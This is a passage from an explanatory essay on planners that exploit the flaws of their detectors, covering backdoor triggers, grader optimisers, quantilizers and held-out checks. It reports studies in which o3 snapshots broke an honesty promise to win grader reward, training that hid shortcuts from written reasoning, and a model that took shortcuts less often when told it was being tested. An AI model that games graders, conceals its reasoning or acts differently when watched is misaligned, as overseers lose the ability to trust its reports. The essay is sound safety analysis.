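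Nobody has a comparable method for neural networks. Detectors that look for unusual activity inside the network can fail, and Christiano and colleagues describe a pair of logical formulas that shows how. The formulas give different outputs on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every component of the altered formula receives every possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so no component receives a rare combination on the trigger. A detector that checks each component separately for unfamiliar activity would therefore pass the trigger as normal.

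### When one side has more computing power

A planner may also be able to spend far more computing power than the detector that checks it. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask what follows from such a gap. They measure each side by the size of the circuit it can run, and compare two possibilities for a task:

- A *transferable attack* is a way of producing inputs that every smaller defender gets wrong too often and can't reliably tell from ordinary ones.
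- A *defence* is a published model with a rule for flagging inputs. Against it, every smaller attacker either fails to cause many errors or changes how often the rule raises a flag.

In the current version of the paper, Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has an attacker that beats every sufficiently smaller defender, a defender that withstands every sufficiently smaller attacker, or both. The result holds when the larger side's size is roughly the square of the smaller side's, for example about a trillion components against fewer than about a million. Earlier work by Gluch and others had to allow a third possibility, a hidden mark that proves who trained a model.

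The proof treats the contest as a game in which the defender scores points for correct answers and for telling attacks from ordinary inputs. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few small circuits, so a circuit of the larger size can carry it out. If the attacker's mixture wins, it is a transferable attack. If the defender's mixture wins, the defender publishes an ordinary classifier and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to use the mixture's own flags or to flag every input on which the mixture and the classifier disagree. A disagreement means that at least one of the two is wrong, because each input in a classification task has only one right answer.

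Encryption can be used to build a task where an attack can go undetected. Each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the right answer is the encrypted bit's value. In ordinary inputs the two bits are equal, so a model can learn to answer correctly by copying the visible bit. The attacker sends inputs whose visible bit is random. A defender that can't break the encryption can't tell these inputs from ordinary ones, and it gets about half of them wrong. The visible bit corresponds to the hospital's vital signs, and the encrypted bit to real recovery. The hospital is in a better position than this defender because doctors can at least measure how an organ is working.

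Gluch and colleagues regard the result as good news either way, because developers can use a defence if there is one, and otherwise they know that no defender of the smaller size would have worked. But the hospital can't learn from the theorem which case it is in, and the guaranteed defence can be very weak. With one choice of constants, an attacker may cause errors on up to a quarter of its inputs without changing the flagging rate at all. If it causes more, the guaranteed change in the rate is only 0.005 percentage points. With a rule that flags about half of all inputs, the hospital would need on the order of 100 million inputs to detect that change. Even then, it would know only that something was wrong with the batch, not which plan to stop.

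The result is different for *generative* tasks, such as writing a treatment plan, where an input can have many acceptable answers. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap in size is a little less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed on this task by doing more computation after it sees the input.

In their task, each question shows the progress so far on a long calculation that nobody can shorten. A valid answer must add at least the square root of the number of steps already done, so a question at step 1,000,000 requires at least 1,000 more. A fixed model can store results only up to the point its training reached. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, then encrypts the question that defeated it so that it looks ordinary. A defender that can compute after the question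 arrives can continue from where the question leaves off and do the next 1,000 steps without repeating the first million.

This suggests that a detector should investigate each proposed plan afresh rather than rely only on a rule fixed during training, but the support for that is limited. The construction relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Deciding whether to trust a score is also a classification task, and Gluch and colleagues show that for classification tasks, a defender that works after seeing the input can always be turned into a fixed one of about the same total size. The practical evidence they cite is mixed. Language models that reason for longer have resisted many kinds of attack better, but when other researchers attacked a range of image defences that do extra work on each input, none improved on fixed defences.

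The attacker in their setting also sends its inputs only once. It can study the published model beforehand, but it can't revise its inputs after the defender has done its extra work. A planner that discards flagged plans and tries again can make those revisions.

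## Can the planner be built so that it does not search for the detector's misses?

Designers could try to reduce the pressure that strong search puts on the detector, instead of looking for a detector that can withstand it. They might give the planner a different kind of goal, make it select plans less strongly, or keep some of their checks out of its objective.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high grade

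In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the search for misses comes from one common design, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's goal is to get the highest possible score. Plans that fool the grader are among the best ways to reach that goal, so a clever enough actor will look for them. Turner calls such an actor a grader optimiser. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this would hold even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

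Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to take school seriously. The first cares about making plans that the mother would rate as hard-working, and the second cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets smarter, they notice flaws in their mother's judgement, such as her tendency to approve of anything involving the gym teacher she has a crush on. A superintelligent version of this child might find that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard gets a rating of ten million from their mental model of her. The second child has no reason to draw the scribble, because it involves no work.

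On this account, a value influences what an agent thinks about next as well as how it judges a finished plan. An agent that wants to make diamonds can foresee that if it checked every possible plan, it would find some that it wrongly expects to produce diamonds. Choosing one of those would leave it with fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to search that way. Its value can then be unreliable about many strange plans without doing harm. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he can avoid going there.

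The argument concerns what the finished agent is trying to do, so developers could still use a grader to give rewards during training. It also allows ordinary planning. Someone who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader optimiser in Turner's sense. The hospital planner is a grader optimiser because its only goal is to find the plan with the highest U.

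### The diamond with impurities

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's design hides the conflict without resolving it. Suppose Byrnes wants diamonds and trains an AI to value them. The AI's concept of "diamond" may differ from his, so it may make something that fits its concept but not his. Byrnes would call this exploiting a loophole, but by the AI's standard it is a clever new way to make lots of diamonds. The AI's wish not to fool itself doesn't prevent this, because what it makes really does fit its own concept.

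Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied mainly to simple, fixed graders used on an enormous space of plans. After they talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that a grader optimiser is an agent whose main or only aim is the grader's output.

Rohin Shah, a third alignment researcher, argued that a search can test the limits of an agent's own concept even if the agent has no wish to exploit it. Suppose an AI that values diamonds runs a huge fleet of factories and thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities. Even a 0.001% saving is large at that scale, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Shah says its planning for efficiency could be described as an implicit search for errors in its concept of a diamond.

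Suppose more impurities always mean lower costs, the designers would accept up to 1%, and the AI's concept allows up to 3%. The cheapest process that the AI accepts has 3% impurities, and the designers would reject it. A more thorough search only gets closer to 3%. Similarly, a hospital planner built to make patients well at the lowest cost would tend to choose treatments that left them barely well by its own standard. Any difference between its standard and the doctors' would then matter for nearly every patient.

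Another participant in the discussion replied that an AI devoted to diamonds would notice the danger. It would prefer savings that raised no question about purity, or commit in advance to not lowering its standard a second time. Turner similarly argues that an agent with its own values may stumble on errors but tries to avoid them, whereas a grader optimiser tries to find them.

Shah agreed that an agent able to reflect on its values would try to avoid errors in them, but thought a good grader could provide similar protection. The grader could reject any plan that made the actor much smarter without also improving the grader. It could examine the actor's reasoning, and even its training history, as well as the finished plan. It would only need to be good enough that this actor could not exploit its errors.

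Shah also asked how the value gets into the agent. If developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an AI for the plan that produced the pictures, they train it to value pictures. Turner's design therefore still needs reliable judgements during training. Shah claimed only that it is unclear which of the two designs is better, not that they are equally good.

Another commenter pointed out that people are a useful test case. They hold values and usually consider only a few plans, yet they fall for scams and join cults. An AI as capable as a society might have to consider as many ideas, and so encounter as many dangerous ones. Turner accepted this as some evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than expected, but thought most such cases involve other people trying to deceive.

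### What would settle the disagreement

Turner's side would need to show that training can instil a value that matches the designers' own closely enough in borderline cases. An agent's caution about being fooled protects only the standard it already has. If that standard counts steady readings as health, the agent will carefully keep the readings steady, sincerely believing that it is protecting health.

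Shah's side would need a grader whose errors stay small on every plan the actor can reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if the score is within ε of true value for every available policy, then choosing the highest-scoring policy loses at most 2ε of value compared with the best one. This is because the score can be at most ε too high for the chosen policy and at most ε too low for the best policy. Small errors on tested examples do not establish that the score is this accurate for every policy, since optimisation can reach policies on which the error is much larger.

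Turner also argued that training with a grader need not produce an agent that cares about grades, because rewards strengthen whatever thinking led to them, which might be thinking about diamonds. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens in practice in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a language model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies then behave differently in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the original model cares more about the grader than about the leaders.

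Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning for capabilities and without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the coding style the grader supposedly preferred over the style users or developers preferred, although the strength of the trend varied.

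So reinforcement learning can produce something like the first of Turner's two children without anyone designing it that way. This does not refute the claim that an agent with the right value would avoid fooling itself, because these snapshots may not have had that value. Nor does it show how a released model behaves after safety training. But it makes Turner's design harder to reach by the usual methods. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the tendency, since working out what the grader will reward helps with many kinds of task. Ordinary training can't easily remove it either, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This could eventually show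 how to train one kind of agent and not the other.

### A limit on how much selection can amplify a mistake

A planner with a flawed goal does less damage if it selects less hard. For best-of-K, the damage has a limit that does not depend on the value model at all. Suppose a share p of the candidates that a planner draws belong to some set B, such as the detector's misses. The winner can be in B only if at least one of the K candidates is. The chance of that is

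1 − (1 − p)^K ≤ Kp

because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Best-of-K therefore makes any set of plans at most K times as likely as it was among the original candidates. This holds however badly the value model scores them.

The same reasoning covers harms of different sizes. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the harm that plan x does. The winner's harm cannot exceed the total harm of all K candidates, so on average it is at most K times the average harm of a single random candidate.

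Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a planner around such a limit and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does not account for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution P of plans that people trust, such as the plans doctors ordinarily make. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

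*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the definition exact. One finds the lowest threshold for which the plans scoring above it make up at most a share q of P. Each of those plans gets the probability P(x)/q. Plans that score exactly at the threshold share whatever probability is left over, and all others get none. No plan's probability ever exceeds P(x)/q, so

expected harm = Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x) · c(x)

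where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. If q is 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a plan drawn from P. Nobody has to know what the harm is or which plans cause it. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, designers can specify a safe class of actions without trusting every action in the class.

A quantilizer also gets higher average scores than best-of-K when both have the same limit on how much more likely they can make any plan. For example, the best of 100 candidates and a random pick from the top 1% can each make a plan at most 100 times as likely as a single random draw would. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 averages 2.51 above the mean, while the random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 above it. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

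### Ten million candidates again

In the earlier calculation, one candidate in a million was a misfire that got past the detector and outscored every ordinary plan. A planner that kept the best of ten million candidates almost always chose such a misfire.

A quantilizer with q at 1% could draw the same ten million candidates, rank them, and pick one at random from the top 100,000. About ten of those would be misses, so it would choose a miss about once in 10,000 decisions. Drawing a billion candidates would not change that rate, because the number of misses and the size of the top 1% would both grow a hundredfold.

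The quantilizer also preserves the detector's full benefit. Without the detector, one candidate in 10,000 would be a misfire, and the quantilizer would choose a misfire about once in 100 decisions. Catching 99% of misfires makes such choices 100 times rarer, however many candidates the planner draws.

The price is a lower score. The best of ten million ordinary plans scores about 5.3, and the quantilizer's choice averages half of that. A smaller q recovers some of the difference:

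| Fraction sampled (q) | Average score of the ordinary plans chosen | Chance of choosing a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

Each row multiplies the risk by ten and adds less to the score than the row before. Experience is a poor guide to where to stop. A hospital that used the 1% setting for 1,000 patients would have about a 90% chance of seeing no misses. If it saw none, the next row would seem to improve the score without adding risk. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing when the reward signal is partly wrong, leaves open when an agent could set the threshold itself.

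Armstrong suggested picking at random among all acceptable plans as a protection against siren worlds, which works the same way. If one plan in 100 is acceptable, this method is a quantilizer with q at 1%. If the standard is so strict that only one plan in ten million passes, the limit gives no useful protection.

### Rare cures and repeated decisions

The limit restricts good plans as much as bad ones. Suppose a cure appears once in 100,000 candidates. A quantilizer with q at 1% would choose it at most once in 1,000 decisions, even if the value model gave it the top score every time. To choose the cure most of the time, q would have to be about one in 100,000, and the quantilizer could then choose a miss up to 10% of the time. If cures are as rare as misses and both outscore everything else, no value of q favours the cure over a miss. Capping how far a search can depart from a base model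 has the same drawback.

Quantilizing is therefore most useful when doing somewhat better than current practice is enough. A hospital, for example, could use it to choose consistently well among familiar treatments, but not to find treatments no doctor would think of.

Repeated use also weakens the protection. A risk of one in 10,000 per patient becomes a 63% chance of at least one miss over 10,000 patients. Running the quantilizer 100 times for one patient and keeping the best-scoring result weakens it faster. The quantilizer can already make a plan 100 times as likely, and choosing the best of 100 runs can multiply that by another 100, for a total of 10,000.

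Limiting the increase is harder still when plans are made in steps. If the planner picks each hour's dose from the top 1% of ordinary doses, a particular 20-hour sequence can become 100^20, or 10^40, times as likely as it was under ordinary dosing. To keep the increase for the whole sequence within a factor of 100, each hourly choice would have to come from the top 79%, which is very weak selection. Quantilizing complete treatment plans would be better, but that requires a trusted distribution of them.

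All of this depends on P, because the limit multiplies any error in P. Suppose the hospital draws its candidates from a model that imitates doctors, and the model proposes misses 100 times as often as the doctors did. The chance of a miss at q = 1% then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Turner also raised this difficulty, and doubted that any useful q exists if P gives all possible plans equal probability. If developers have already trained the model to propose plans that score well under U, its ordinary proposals are already the results of a search, and q limits only the last step.

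A quantilizer may also stop being one. *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. If plans that hand a decision to an ordinary maximiser are fairly common in P and score well, the quantilizer may choose one.

### A second detector that the planner never sees

Designers who need stronger search can instead keep some of their checks out of that search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that an AI is less likely to exploit a helper model if it pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. Exploitation becomes more likely again if the AI has a lot of computing power for finding an exploit, or understands its situation well enough to know about the helper.

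How people use the check matters as much as how they build it. Suppose the hospital's planner again keeps the best of ten million candidates, so nearly every winner is a misfire that the first detector missed. A second detector, built from separate data and never shown to the planner, catches 99% of these misfires. If the hospital runs the second detector once per patient and gives standard care whenever it flags the winner, about 1% of patients receive a misfire and almost all the rest receive standard care.

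Now suppose the staff rerun the search after every flag instead of falling back on standard care. Only about one search in 22,000 produces a good plan, while one in 100 produces a misfire that the second detector also misses. Because the staff repeat the search until a plan passes, about 99.5% of patients receive a misfire. The planner still has no access to the second detector, but the retries make that detector part of the search.

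Developers can also make a held-out check less reliable, though more slowly, by using it to compare versions of a planner. Suppose they test 50 equally good versions on the same held-out cases, and chance makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring version will look about 2.25 points better than it is. The check is therefore most informative the first time it influences a decision, and developers need to keep count of later uses.

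Fresh labels from outside last longer, since each one comes from a new observation. They kept training stable in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, but a small sample can miss rare misfires. Suppose doctors examine a random 1% of the hospital's 10,000 patients, looking beyond the readings that the value model uses. If there is one misfire in every 100 plans, these examinations, about 100 in total, have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If there is one in every 10,000, the chance is only 1%.

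### Watching the search as well as its result

A search can leave traces that its final choice does not. An attacker who can only send inputs to an image classifier and read its answers may need tens of thousands of very similar images to find one that works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that examines the sequence of inputs instead of each input alone. It first looks for groups of similar images, using a partly random comparison that the attacker cannot see. It then checks whether the classifier's successive answers are related, as they are when each new input depends on earlier results. This second step helps avoid flagging harmless sequences, such as frames from a surveillance camera. The detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences with false alarms of at most 6%, compared with 97%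 and 42% for another leading method.

A planner is harder to judge in this way because it has to search to find good treatments, so signs of a search would not show that it was looking for the detector's misses. The hospital would need a more specific pattern, such as a run of flagged plans followed by a slightly altered one that passes. A planner guided by the value model's internal workings might need few trials and so leave little evidence to examine.

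Planners built from language models often write out their reasoning, which gives people another view of the search. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this as a boon for safety researchers, though an incomplete one. Training on the reasoning can also easily spoil it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, the terms models use when discussing such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

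The penalty had made the written reasoning, previously a signal about the search, another target for training. Anyone who judged this run by that reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. If the features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, silent shortcuts became about four times as common. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

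Leaving a check out of the objective may not be enough if the planner can recognise the check. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar problem in some of their tests, where a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

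A check that the planner recognises measures only how it behaves when it expects a check. The hospital's examinations of random patients are less prone to this problem if staff choose the patients after the planner has made its plans.
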